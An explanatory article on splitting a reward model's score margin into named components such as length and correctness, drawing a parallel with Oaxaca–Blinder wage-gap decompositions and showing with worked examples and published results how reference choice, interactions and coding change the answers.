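# Splitting a reward model's preference into named causes, and the limits of doing so

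## Reward models and the gap between two scores

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and estimates, as a single number, how good the response is. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person or another model picked the better of two responses. They then use its scores to steer a language model towards high-scoring responses. The difference between a reward model's scores for two responses to the same prompt is called the margin. The margin shows which response the model prefers and how strongly, but not why. Researchers have therefore tried to divide margins into named parts, such as length, accuracy or tone. Economists have divided wage gaps between groups of workers in a similar way for about fifty years, and the choices that cause problems for their results also arise with reward models.

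### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models are built from language models. A language model converts a text into a long list of numbers, called its final hidden state, and a last layer uses that list to predict the next word. To make a reward model, developers replace the last layer with a small linear one that outputs a single score. *RRC* (2026), a paper on reward signals for reinforcement learning, calls these models discriminative, as distinct from generative reward models, which write a judgement in words. Decomposing a preference requires a numerical gap between two scores, which discriminative models provide directly.

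*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, established the usual recipe. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the team broke each ranking into all the pairs it implied, so a ranking of nine responses yielded 36 pairs. Labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. The team also split the labelers into five groups and trained reward models with one group left out. These models predicted the choices of the labelers they had trained on with 72.4 percent accuracy, and those of the left-out group with 69.6 percent. The margin between two scores is therefore a rough estimate of human preference. Dividing it into parts explains how the model scored the responses, which may not match the labelers' reasons.

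The formula that connects comparisons to scores goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952. In their original version, which *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) sets beside the modern one, each item has a positive strength w, and item A beats item B with probability w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r gives the form that reward models use:

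P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the margin. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a margin of 1 gives about 73 percent, and a margin of 6 gives 99.8 percent. The margin is the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers A. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). This loss is 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 points and 2.13 when it trails by 2.

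In reinforcement learning, the language model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make the better-scoring responses more likely. REINFORCE leave-one-out, a simple algorithm covered in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), subtracts from each response's score the average score of the others. Scores of 6, 2 and 1 become 4.5, −1.5 and −3, so the first response becomes more likely and the other two less likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original language model, because the reward model's scores are least reliable on text unlike its training data.

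Reward models are no longer the only source of such scores. Reinforcement learning on tasks that can be checked by a program or graded with a rubric is now "a standard stage of post-training", according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). Learning from preferences is still used for what the textbook describes as style and subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify. People most want to know what a score consists of when it measures these qualities.

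### Why only margins carry meaning

Adding a constant c to every score for a given prompt doesn't change the preference probability, because the new margin, (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c), equals r(A) − r(B). Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves this for a constant that varies by prompt, and concludes that a reward model's zero level is arbitrary for each prompt.

The constant also drops out of training. In the leave-one-out calculation, it appears in both the score and the average, so subtraction removes it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows more generally that two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt lead to the same optimal language model under the usual penalty for drift. Because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to one, the constant adds the same amount to the objective whatever the language model does. The constant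 can still make learning noisier, which is one reason for subtracting an average. OpenAI's team used this freedom to shift its scores so that the labelers' demonstration answers averaged zero.

Training compares responses to the same prompt, so it gives no direct evidence about how scores on different prompts compare. A score of 4 on a cookery question and a score of 3 on a legal one do not show that the cookery answer is better. *ResponseRank* (2025), which studies how to learn the strength of preferences, states more generally that comparisons are meaningful only between items, or features of items, that are connected by similar comparisons in training. The network still produces a zero level for every prompt, because it uses the same weights throughout, but the training comparisons do not test that level.

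Margins from different reward models can't be compared directly. Nadaf (2026) used *reward-lens*, a software library for looking inside reward models, to run two public models on about 695 pairs of responses each. Average margins across four categories ranged from 4.5 to 9.4 in Skywork-Reward and from 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM, which combines 19 separate objectives. A margin of 0.1 is therefore negligible in Skywork-Reward but large in ArmoRM.

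### What a decomposition might answer

A decomposition of a margin is a list of named components with signed amounts that add up to the margin, with any remainder stated. It is harder to say what the amounts mean than to make them add up, since anyone can include a component called "other". Zhao gives the example of two answers to a medical prompt, where the preferred answer is more cautious and the rejected one is shorter but omits a critical caveat. The label does not show how much the rater valued caution or brevity. A reward model learns to score answers from many such labels, and someone trying to explain a score may be asking any of three questions.

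One way to explain the gap between two scores is to trace how the model computed it. In a discriminative model, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state, and that state is a sum of outputs from the network's layers. Nadaf uses this to split the score exactly into one amount for each part of each layer. Subtracting one response's amounts from the other's splits the gap exactly too. But these amounts belong to parts of the network, and the split doesn't show which of them, if any, correspond to causes such as length or accuracy.

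One can also ask how changing the text would change the gap. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, had a language model rewrite responses along 15 attributes, including helpfulness, harmlessness and verbosity, and checked whether the reward model's preference flipped. In their example, which used a prompt about school exams, making the preferred answer vaguer lowered its score but left it ahead, while making it encourage cheating reversed the preference.

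Even an exact account of the computation can be a poor guide to what an intervention will do. Nadaf tested this inside the network by swapping a part's output between the two responses and measuring the change in score. The parts with the largest amounts in the exact sum were not the ones whose replacement changed the score most. The average rank correlation between the two orderings was −0.256 in Skywork-Reward and −0.027 in ArmoRM, where 1 would mean full agreement.

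*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examines which attributes go with high scores across many texts, using people's ratings of AI responses. Length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey had not asked participants about it. Yet the attribute weights from first turns of conversations predicted which of two later responses from the same model a participant preferred in only 54.8 percent of 17,908 pairs, against 50 percent for guessing. An attribute can have the strongest association with ratings across a whole collection and still explain little about a particular pair. One possible reason is that the relevant attributes and their weights change with each prompt and pair of responses, as the theoretical account in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) allows.

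### A worked example

An invented reward model shows how far the answers can diverge even when nothing is hidden. Let

reward = L + 2C + 3LC

where L is 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one, and C is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The term 3LC is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. Extra length is worth 1 point in a wrong response and 4 in a correct one.

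| | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 2 |
| Long | 1 | 6 |

A short, wrong response scores 0 and a long, correct one scores 6. The share of this gap attributed to length depends on whether the response is lengthened or corrected first. If it is lengthened first, the score rises from 0 to 1, and correcting it then raises the score to 6, so length gets 1 point and correctness gets 5. If it is corrected first, the score rises from 0 to 2, and lengthening it then raises the score to 6, so length gets 4 points and correctness gets 2.

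| Convention | Length | Correctness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length added first | 1 | 5 | none listed |
| Correctness added first | 4 | 2 | none listed |
| Average of the two orders | 2.5 | 3.5 | none listed |
| Interaction listed separately | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Every row adds up to 6. The average over all orders, called the Shapley value, is appealing because it treats the factors alike, giving each half of the interaction. That equal split is also a convention. More data would not help to choose between the rows, because the formula is already fully known.

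Even the last row depends on how one writes the formula. If we replace L with S, which is 1 for a short response, the same four scores follow from 1 − S + 5C − 3SC. The coefficient on correctness changes from 2 to 5, although the model is the same, because the coefficient gives the value of correctness when the other variable is zero, and zero now means "long".

Like the order of addition, the choice of which response to rewrite can change the measured effect. In the invented model, lengthening the short, wrong response raises its score by 1, while shortening the long, correct response lowers its score by 4. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested proposed explanations in both directions, adding a behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. With the most successful explainer on one reward model, the addition raised the score in 65 percent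 of cases, the removal lowered it in 59 percent, and both worked in only 48 percent. Some of the failures may come from imperfect rewrites, but the two effects can differ even with perfect rewrites, as they do in the invented model.

The association between length and score across many texts also depends on the mix of texts. If half of both the long and short responses are correct, long responses average 3.5 and short ones 1, a difference of 2.5. If 80 percent of long responses are correct and only 20 percent of short ones, the averages are 5 and 0.4. The difference is then 4.6, which is more than lengthening could add to any response, because it also includes the effect of long responses being correct more often. A network could compute these four scores by adding three terms or by treating each case separately, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which it does.

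### The trouble with percentage shares

When such results are reported as shares, the shares depend on the order in which the components are changed. In the comparison above, length explains 17 percent of the preference in one order, 67 percent in the other, and 42 percent (2.5 out of 6) in the averaged row. When components pull in opposite directions, shares can also be negative or exceed 100 percent. For example, a short, correct response scores 2 and a long, wrong one scores 1, so the margin is 1. Starting from the long, wrong response, shortening it first lowers the score by 1 and correcting it then raises the score by 2, so correctness explains 200 percent of the margin and length −100 percent. In the other order, the figures are 500 and −400 percent.

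Percentage shares become inflated when the margin is close to zero. Suppose the short, correct response also has a clumsy opening that lowers its score by 0.9 points. The margin falls to 0.1, and correctness, whose averaged contribution is still 3.5 points, now accounts for 3,500 percent of it. At a margin of exactly zero the share is undefined, even though large components may be cancelling each other out. A share can also look clean when the gap is trivial. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026), a method for building training data, scores each pair by an "attribution ratio", which indicates how far one chosen criterion drives the quality gap. The method also favours pairs with a large gap, because a pair with a perfect ratio but almost no gap is almost useless for training. Reporting each contribution in signed points, alongside the margin, avoids most of these problems.

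### What to ask of any split

Length was worth 1 point measured from the short, wrong response and 4 points measured from the long, correct one, so an amount is incomplete unless it is reported with the response used as the reference.

Splitting a preference into components requires labeling them and justifying the labels. The component labeled "length" in the example could instead be detail, effort, or the number of examples given. Recoding long as short was enough to change the coefficient on correctness.

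Starting from the short, wrong response, changing only the length adds 1 point and changing only the correctness adds 2, which leaves 3 of the 6 points unexplained. In the invented model, those 3 points all come from the interaction between length and correctness, but in a real reward model they could just as well come from an attribute that nobody thought to name.

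## Splitting a wage gap, and why the reference group matters

The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition splits the difference between two groups' average wages into two parts. The explained part is associated with differences in measured characteristics, such as schooling and experience. The unexplained part is the rest, which arises because the same characteristics are associated with different pay in the two groups. To calculate either part, an economist has to choose a reference pay formula, usually that of one of the groups. The size of each part depends on this choice, much as the value of length in the invented reward model depended on whether the response was already correct. In some data, changing the reference even changes the sign of a part.

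### Where the method came from

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for comparing rates, such as the death rates of two populations. One population may have a higher death rate because it has more old people, or because people of any given age die more often there. Demographers already adjusted for age by applying each population's age-specific death rates to one standard population. Kitagawa instead split the difference between the two rates into parts. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, describe a two-part version of her method, with one component for the make-up of the populations and one for the rates within each category, and a three-part version that adds the interaction between them.

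Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a similar division in economics in 1973, using linear regression. Neither knew of Kitagawa's paper. Blinder did cite the sociologist Otis Duncan for a technique "almost the same as mine", and Duncan had helped to popularize Kitagawa's method in sociology, according to Cotton's *On the Decomposition of Wage Differentials* (1988), so Blinder seems to have learned of the idea indirectly. Regression can handle characteristics measured in years or dollars as well as categories. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that Kitagawa's method and the regression method give the same result only when the outcome is yes or no, every characteristic is a set of categories and the regression is linear.

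In *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets*, Oaxaca (1973) tried to work out how much discrimination American women faced at work on average, and where the gap between men's and women's pay came from. Gary Becker had defined discrimination by comparing the observed wage ratio with the ratio that would hold if nobody discriminated. That second ratio can't be observed, so Oaxaca made two alternative assumptions about it. Without discrimination, employers would either pay men by the formula they now used for women, or pay women by the formula they now used for men. As Cotton recounts, Oaxaca calculated the split under each assumption and took the results as the ends of a range in which the true values presumably lay.

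### From two regressions to two parts

Suppose that schooling is the only measured characteristic. A regression fits a straight line to the wages in each group. The line has an intercept a, which is the predicted wage at zero years of schooling, and a slope b, which is the extra pay that goes with each further year. Let a₁, b₁ and S₁ be the intercept, slope and average schooling for men, and a₂, b₂ and S₂ the same for women. Individual workers earn more or less than their group's line predicts, but a least-squares line always passes through the group's averages, so the individual errors drop out:

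men's average wage = a₁ + b₁S₁

women's average wage = a₂ + b₂S₂

Subtracting the women's average from the men's gives

gap = (a₁ − a₂) + b₁S₁ − b₂S₂

The last two terms mix differences in schooling with differences in the pay for schooling. To separate them, add and subtract b₁S₂, the value of women's schooling at men's rate of pay:

gap = b₁(S₁ − S₂) + [(a₁ − a₂) + (b₁ − b₂)S₂]

The term before the square brackets is the explained part, and the brackets hold the unexplained part. Men's slope sets the value of a year of schooling here, so men are the reference group. Adding and subtracting b₂S₁ makes women the reference group, and the algebra is just as sound:

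gap = b₂(S₁ − S₂) + [(a₁ − a₂) + (b₁ − b₂)S₁]

With several characteristics, each has its own slope, and the explained part is the sum of each characteristic's difference in averages times its slope. *The challenge of measuring labor market discrimination against women* (Oaxaca, 2007) derives the general version. It uses the logarithm of wages, as is conventional, so a small gap in log wages is roughly the percentage difference in wages.

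In an invented labour market, men earn 5 plus 2.0 for each year of schooling and have 14 years of schooling on average. Women earn 7 plus 1.5 for each year and have 12 years on average. Men's average wage is therefore 33 and women's is 25, a gap of 8. Both ways of splitting this gap can be shown with four wages.

| | 12 years of schooling | 14 years of schooling |
|---|---|---|
| Women's pay formula | 25 | 28 |
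| Men's pay formula | 29 | 33 |

The 25 and the 33 are real averages, and the other two are counterfactual. Women would average 29 if employers applied the men's formula to them, and men would average 28 under the women's formula. At men's rates, the two extra years of schooling are worth 33 − 29 = 4, which leaves 4 unexplained. At women's rates, they are worth 28 − 25 = 3, which leaves 5. Schooling therefore explains either half or three-eighths of the gap, depending on whose rates are used.

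The two answers differ by 1 because men have more schooling and also earn more for each year of it. The three-part version lists that point separately:

gap = b₂(S₁ − S₂) + [(a₁ − a₂) + (b₁ − b₂)S₂] + (b₁ − b₂)(S₁ − S₂)

In the example, this gives 3 for schooling, 4 for the pay formula and 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the interaction. Using men's rates adds the 1 to the explained part, and using women's rates adds it to the unexplained part. Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, objects to both choices. A cup of instant coffee needs both powder and water, so it makes no sense to credit all the pleasure of drinking it to whichever was added last.

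Listing the interaction separately still requires choosing a reference group. The formula above starts from women's wages. Giesecke and Jann (2024), in *Decomposition Methods in the Social Sciences*, also give the version that starts from men's, which in the example yields 4 for schooling, 5 for the pay formula and −1 for the interaction. Naszodi studied changes over time, where the earlier date is a natural starting point, but neither group is a natural starting point when comparing men and women.

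### References that belong to neither group

Choosing one group's formula as the standard means assuming that its members already receive the right pay. Oaxaca points out that using the men's formula implies that employers underpay women, while using the women's implies that employers overpay men. Researchers commonly choose the men's formula, reasoning that equal treatment usually means treating women as employers already treat men.

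Cotton rejected both assumptions in a study of the wages of white and Black men. If Black workers' current pay were the nondiscriminatory standard, they would have no economic reason to want discrimination to end, and if white workers' current pay were the standard, white workers would lose nothing when it ended. Cotton argued that employers overvalue one group and undervalue the other, and that the underpayment subsidizes the overpayment, so both groups' pay formulas would change if discrimination ended. Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo (2010), in *Decomposition Methods in Economics*, make a similar point about trade unions. Abolishing unions would probably change the wages of non-union workers too, so their current wages are a poor guide to what everyone would earn without unions.

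One option is to use a reference formula between the two groups' formulas. Reimers, in 1983, gave each group's formula equal weight. In the schooling example, the midpoint formula is 6 plus 1.75 per year, under which men would average 30.5 and women 27. Schooling then explains 3.5 points of the gap. The other 4.5 points remain because men's actual average is 2.5 above their average under this formula and women's is 2 below theirs. Kitagawa's two-part method used the same kind of average, which corresponds to the averaged row in the reward-model example.

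Cotton considered equal weights arbitrary and weighted each group's formula by its share of employed men, about 90 percent for white men and 9 percent for Black men. Cotton reasoned that ending discrimination would change the majority's pay less than the minority's. The method was applied to 1980 census records for 21,341 white and 2,785 Black men, whose typical hourly wages were $7.48 and $6.04. Differences in characteristics explained 4.6 percent of the gap in log wages at Black men's rates and 51.5 percent at white men's rates, partly because an extra year of schooling went with about 4 percent more pay for Black men and about 8 percent more for white men. Cotton's weights gave 49.1 percent, close to the upper figure because the white formula had most of the weight. That result therefore depends mostly on the assumption that the fair formula would be close to white men's.

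A different aim leads to the opposite weights. Giesecke and Jann connect the unexplained part to the average effect of a treatment, namely being paid by the women's formula. In the example, the unexplained part is 4 at men's rates, which is what women lose under that formula, and 5 at women's rates, which is what men would lose under it. The average over all workers weights the 4 by women's share of the workforce and the 5 by men's, which amounts to weighting the men's formula by the share of women. If men make up 60 percent of workers, the explained part is 3.4 under this rule and 3.6 under Cotton's. Giesecke and Jann had not seen anyone use the rule, although it has a clear interpretation.

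### How pooling can inflate the explained part

Neumark in 1988, and Oaxaca and Ransom in 1994, took the reference from a single regression on all the workers. Oaxaca describes this choice as particularly appealing. The analyst doesn't have to choose a weight by hand, because the weights follow from how much the characteristics vary within each group's data.

The trouble is that the pooled regression does not include sex. Suppose that employers pay both groups 2 for each year of schooling, but pay every man a flat 4 more. Men again average 14 years and women 12. The gap is 8, and because the slopes are equal, the split is 4 explained and 4 unexplained whichever group serves as the reference. A regression that leaves out sex will still pick up some of the flat bonus, because workers with more schooling are more often men. The standard formula for a missing variable gives the size of the error:

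pooled slope = true slope + flat bonus × Cov(schooling, being a man) / Var(schooling)

With equal numbers of men and women, and a variance of 4 in schooling within each group, the covariance is 0.5 and the overall variance is 5. The pooled slope is therefore 2 + 4 × 0.5 / 5 = 2.4. The explained part rises to 4.8 and the unexplained part falls to 3.2, although nobody's schooling or pay has changed. Giesecke and Jann, who give the algebra for work experience, remark that sex then explains part of the difference between the sexes.

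In 2008, Fortin and Jann separately proposed keeping the pooled regression but adding an indicator for the worker's group. In the example, this restores the slope of 2, and the coefficient on the indicator is the unexplained 4. But the regression forces both groups to share the same slopes, so it cannot divide the unexplained part into an advantage for men and a disadvantage for women.

Giesecke and Jann ran all these versions on one survey of 2,642 men and 2,820 women, using years of education and full-time work experience. The gap in log wages was 0.2053, so men's typical wage was about 23 percent higher than women's.

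| Reference | Explained | Unexplained | Explained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's formula | 0.0905 | 0.1148 | 44% |
| Women's formula | 0.0739 | 0.1314 | 36% |
| Midpoint | 0.0822 | 0.1231 | 40% |
| Weighted by group shares | 0.0825 | 0.1228 | 40% |
| Pooled, without a group indicator | 0.0950 | 0.1103 | 46% |
| Pooled, with a group indicator | 0.0825 | 0.1228 | 40% |

The pooled regression without a group indicator attributes more of the gap to characteristics than either group's own formula does, so its estimate falls outside the range of the other two. The other differences are modest. The interaction is 0.0165 with a standard error of 0.0132, too small to distinguish from zero in this sample. Under every reference, the women's slightly higher education in the survey narrows the gap, but the men's greater experience more than offsets this. In every row, characteristics explain a bit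 less than half of the gap.

### When the sign depends on the reference

Results like these may be why many economists have treated the choice as minor. Fortin and colleagues give the alternative versions in a footnote and, for simplicity, use one for most of their survey. But Naszodi found that the choice mattered in census data on how often people marry or live with someone of their own educational level. In Romania between 1977 and 1992, the estimated effect of changing preferences on the share of such couples was negative when measured from the starting point. Adding the interaction made it positive. The choice also affected the sign of a component for France and Hungary, but it made little difference to the American and Portuguese results.

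In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) searched systematically for such reversals. They used records of 3,429 intensive-care patients to split the gap between men's and women's death rates in hospital. The characteristics they used to explain the gap were age, type of intensive-care unit, heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and urine output. They made 139 subsets that an analyst might plausibly work with, such as patients in one age band or one type of unit, along with 100 random samples of 50 or 30 percent of the patients. For each subset they calculated the split with men as the reference and then with women, and counted a flip if the explained or the unexplained part changed sign.

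They repeated the analysis with five methods of predicting deaths. The Oaxaca–Blinder approach also applies to nonlinear models, because one can train a model on one group and average its predictions over the other group's patients. The most complex method was TabPFN, a transformer with 25 million parameters that its developers had already trained to make predictions from tables of data.

| Model | Subsets with a flip (of 139) | Significant at 5% |
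|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 27 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 29 | 2 |
| Neural network | 62 | 17 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 62 | 10 |
| TabPFN | 76 | 19 |

An estimate is significant at the 5 percent level if chance alone would produce an estimate that far from zero less than 5 percent of the time. Quintero and colleagues called a flip significant if either of its two estimates passed this test. A significant flip can therefore pair a clearly positive estimate with a negative one whose true value may be zero. The subsets also overlap heavily because they all come from the same patients, so the counts do not come from 139 independent trials. The table shows that flips occur in ordinary medical data, but it is much weaker evidence of how often to expect them elsewhere.

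More flexible models did not reduce flips in these data, and TabPFN had nearly three times as many as linear regression. The pattern was less regular in a second search, which covered the incomes and health insurance of full-time workers in the 2016 American Community Survey. For income, linear regression produced flips in 35 of 217 comparisons, and a model built from decision trees produced them in 29.

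### One group of patients, two conclusions

One of the two significant flips with linear regression came from 816 patients whose heart rate on admission was between the 50th and 75th percentiles. Men's death rate was 0.035 (3.5 percentage points) higher than women's. With women as the reference, the explained part was 0.021 and significant at the 1 percent level. A doctor might conclude that the men arrived in worse condition and look for causes before admission. With men as the reference, the explained part was −0.007, which suggests that the men's condition on arrival gave them a slight advantage or none, and the unexplained part rose from 0.014 to 0.042.

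Multiplying the published slopes by the differences in averages shows where the reversal came from. The men were 3.9 years older on average. Among women, the risk of death rose with age, so the age difference adds about 0.015 to the explained part at women's rates. The fitted slope for age among men in this subset was almost zero, so the same difference adds almost nothing at men's rates. The men's temperatures were also slightly higher, and higher temperature went with fewer deaths among men, which lowers the explained part by about 0.008 at men's rates. Quintero and colleagues illustrate the reversal with heart rate, whose slope is positive for women and negative for men. Its contribution is small, about 0.003 at women's rates and −0.001 at men's.

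These slopes come from a few hundred patients of each sex, and it is hard to believe that age makes no difference to men's survival in intensive care, as the model implies. The 0.035 gap has a standard error of 0.023, so it may be due to chance. For the same patients, XGBoost and TabPFN gave a positive explained part under both references, and it was larger with men as the reference, the reverse of the linear result. An analyst who ran only one regression with one reference would have missed these disagreements.

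### Why flips are not just noise

A larger sample would give steadier slopes but would not necessarily prevent flips. Quintero and colleagues show this by simulating blood pressure in two groups. They set every quantity themselves, so there is no sampling error and the model is correct. One group has an average body mass index of 25 and the other 27. Blood pressure is 110.4 plus 1.0 per unit of the index in the lighter group, and 100 plus 1.4 per unit in the heavier group. The averages are 135.4 and 137.8, a gap of −2.4. With the lighter group as the reference, −2.0 is explained and −0.4 is unexplained. With the heavier group as the reference, −2.8 is explained and the unexplained part flips to 0.4.

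With a single characteristic, the unexplained part is the vertical distance between the two groups' lines, measured at one group's average or the other's, so it changes sign only if the lines cross between the two averages. In the blood-pressure example, they do cross between the averages, at an index of 26, so each group's line is higher at one of the two points. In the schooling example, the pay lines cross at 4 years, far below the averages of 12 and 14 years, and men's line is higher at both. The explained part is the difference in averages multiplied by one slope or the other, so with one characteristic it changes sign only if the slopes have opposite signs.

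To find out how common such cases are, the team calculated what fraction of all possible slopes and intercepts would produce a flip. They first rescaled every characteristic so that its average is 0 in one group and 1 in the other. Each difference in averages is then 1, so the explained part is the sum of the reference group's slopes. If every slope is equally likely to take any value between −M and M, each group's sum is as likely to be positive as negative. The two sums are independent, so their signs disagree exactly half of the time, for any M and any number of characteristics. The unexplained part flips in a quarter of cases with one characteristic, and this fraction approaches a half as more are added.

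The disagreement can also be much larger than the gap. In another of their constructions, the gap is always 1, while the groups' averages on the characteristic are 200 apart. With slopes of 0.055 and −0.045, the explained part is 11 or −9. A small difference in slopes matters more when the groups' averages are further apart.

In real data, the explained part flips less than half the time. With linear regression, it flipped in only 11 of the 139 hospital subsets. Quintero and colleagues point out that real slopes are not spread evenly over all possible values. Most things that raise the risk of death for men also raise it for women, so the slopes usually share a sign. The unexplained part keeps its sign when the group with the higher intercept also gains more from its characteristics, as might happen if one group has both higher starting pay and larger raises for experience. This condition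 held in 182 of 400 comparisons in the American survey data. It never held in the hospital data, possibly because the records left out important influences such as chronic illness. The proof shows that flips don't require a contrived example, but its one-half figure assumes evenly spread slopes and doesn't predict how often flips occur in a typical study.

### Reporting both references

The midpoint reference averages the two results, but Quintero and colleagues object that this hides the disagreement that matters. An explained part of 0.007 could come from estimates of 0.006 and 0.008, which agree, or from the heart-rate subset's 0.021 and −0.007, which do not. They have a similar objection to pooled references, because an analyst still has to choose how to pool. In a study of wages, the pooled formula at least represents how employers would pay people if they did not discriminate, but a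 comparison of two hospitals may have no equivalent standard.

Another response is that each reference group suits a different question, as in the treatment-effect reading, so the analyst should pick the one that fits. That works when someone has a definite change in mind, such as moving women onto the men's pay scale. The team doubts it works in general. If managers want to know whether their hospital has more deaths than another because of its patients or its care, it is unclear why they should start from one hospital's patients and not the other's.

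They advise always reporting the split under both references. Some published studies already do, while others use one reference and don't explain why they left out the other. In the schooling example, the two results of 3 and 4 would support the claim that schooling contributes to the gap, with some doubt about how much. For the heart-rate patients, reporting both results would show that linear regression cannot settle whether the men arrived at greater risk than the women.

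## Naming the parts of a wage gap and reading what is unexplained

Choosing a reference group determines the sizes of the explained and unexplained parts of a wage gap. Many studies also divide the unexplained part among schooling, occupation and other characteristics, but this division depends on how the economist codes the data. The unexplained total measures discrimination only under assumptions that economists cannot confirm from wage records, though readers often take it as such a measure.

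### Moving the zero of schooling

In the schooling example, men earn 5 plus 2.0 for each year of schooling, and women earn 7 plus 1.5 for each year. At men's rates, 4 points of the gap of 8 are unexplained. The difference in intercepts contributes 5 − 7 = −2 to those 4 points, and the difference in slopes contributes 6, which is 0.5 a year over the average woman's 12 years. An economist might conclude that women's higher basic pay narrows the gap by 2 and that their lower returns to schooling widen it by 6.

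Now suppose the economist counts schooling as years beyond 12. The slopes stay the same, but each intercept becomes the wage at 12 years, which is 29 for men and 25 for women. The intercepts now differ by 4. The average woman has zero years beyond 12, so the difference in slopes contributes nothing, and returns to schooling no longer seem to matter.

| Schooling counted from | Intercepts | Returns to schooling | Total unexplained |
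|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | −2 | 6 | 4 |
| 12 years | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 16 years | 6 | −2 | 4 |

The explained part stays at 4 in every row because moving the zero lowers both groups' average schooling by the same amount, so the difference is still two years. The intercept component is the pay gap between a man and a woman who are both at zero. When zero means no schooling, this compares people who never went to school, and the data may not include any. Recoding "long" as "short" in the invented reward model changed the coefficient on correctness for the same reason.

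*A Simple Solution to the Identification Problem in Detailed Wage Decompositions* (Yun, 2003) gives the example of replacing age with age minus 18, which moves the zero. Because the zero of a continuous variable can be put anywhere, Yun concludes that economists have to follow the custom in their field. Custom works reasonably well for work experience, where zero describes someone starting a first job, but a test score has no such natural starting point.

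### Which category to leave out

The problem is harder to avoid with categories such as industry or region. A regression handles them with indicators, variables that are 1 for workers in a category and 0 for everyone else. It has to leave one category out, because the last indicator would add no information. The omitted category serves as the zero. F. L. Jones argued in 1983 that dividing the unexplained part in this way is usually "arbitrary and uninterpretable".

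Yun illustrates the point with two invented groups, A and B, whose workers fall into three categories. Average log wages are 0.76 in group A and 0.61 in group B. The gap is 0.15, of which −0.12 is explained and 0.27 is unexplained.

| Omitted category | Intercepts | Categories | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.2 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Second | −0.3 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Third | 0.8 | −0.53 | 0.27 |

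The intercept component is the pay gap within the omitted category. Group A earns 0.2 less than group B in the first category, 0.3 less in the second and 0.8 more in the third. Whichever of these gaps the economist puts in the intercept, the rest of the 0.27 total is assigned to the categories. The total is the same whichever category is omitted, because it is the average of the three gaps weighted by group A's shares of 20, 30 and 50 percent.

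Oaxaca and Ransom (1999), in *Identification in Detailed Wage Decompositions*, established the general result that the contribution of a set of categories to the unexplained part changes with the omitted category, but its contribution to the explained part does not. This stability applies only to the set as a whole. In Yun's example, the three categories together always contribute −0.12 to the explained part, but the second category alone contributes −0.06, 0 or −0.18, depending on which category the economist omits.

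Fortin and colleagues show the effect in real data on American men's and women's wages in 2000. The gap in log wages was 0.233, of which 0.036 was unexplained at men's rates. They grouped industries into four broad sectors and used one as the omitted category. When they omitted the sector that includes construction and transport, differences in industry pay contributed −0.092 to the unexplained part, with a standard error of 0.033. When they omitted education, health and public administration, the contribution was 0.014, with a standard error of 0.028. Analysts using the same workers and equivalent regressions could therefore report either that industry pay significantly narrows the gap or that it has no clear effect, depending on which sector they omit.

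### Averaging over the omitted categories

Yun's solution is to calculate the split with each category omitted in turn and average the results. An economist can get the same answer from one regression by subtracting the mean of the category coefficients, counting the omitted category's as zero, from each coefficient and adding that mean to the intercept. In the example, this normalisation gives 0.1 to the intercepts and 0.17 to the categories, whichever category the regression omitted.

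The result no longer depends on the omitted category, but it depends on how finely the economist draws the categories. Suppose a statistical office splits Yun's third category into two halves with identical pay. The gaps within categories are now −0.2, −0.3, 0.8 and 0.8, and their simple average is 0.275. The decomposition therefore assigns 0.275 to the intercepts and −0.005 to the categories, although nobody's job or pay has changed.

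Weighting each category by its share of each group's workers would solve that problem and attribute 0.15 to the intercepts and 0.12 to the categories. Yun rejects these weights because they force the categories to contribute nothing to either group's average wage, so the categories' explained contribution of −0.12 and unexplained contribution of 0.12 must cancel. That is a reasonable objection to weighting by shares, but it does not make equal weights correct.

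Fortin and colleagues consider the search for a general solution misguided. They quote a later paper in which Yun accepts that "some degree of arbitrariness in deriving a normalized equation is unavoidable". They advise choosing a zero that is meaningful for the question being studied. For example, many studies of education use high-school graduates as the omitted category, so the intercept component describes the gap among high-school graduates and readers can compare it across studies.

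One can also report the unexplained gap within each category. With other characteristics held at women's averages, the gaps in the four sectors were 0.128 in the sector with construction and transport, 0.022 in manufacturing, 0.004 in education, health and public administration, and 0.048 in other services. When these gaps are weighted by women's employment, other services account for 58 percent of the unexplained part. These figures are the same whichever sector the regression omits. They show how the unexplained gap is distributed among groups of workers, but do not measure how much industry itself contributes to it.

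### Why the unexplained part is not discrimination

The undivided total does not depend on any of these codings. In the schooling example, the 4 unexplained points would measure pay discrimination if men and women with the same schooling were alike in everything else that affects pay, and if discrimination had not affected how much schooling they had. If either condition fails, the unexplained part can be too large or too small.

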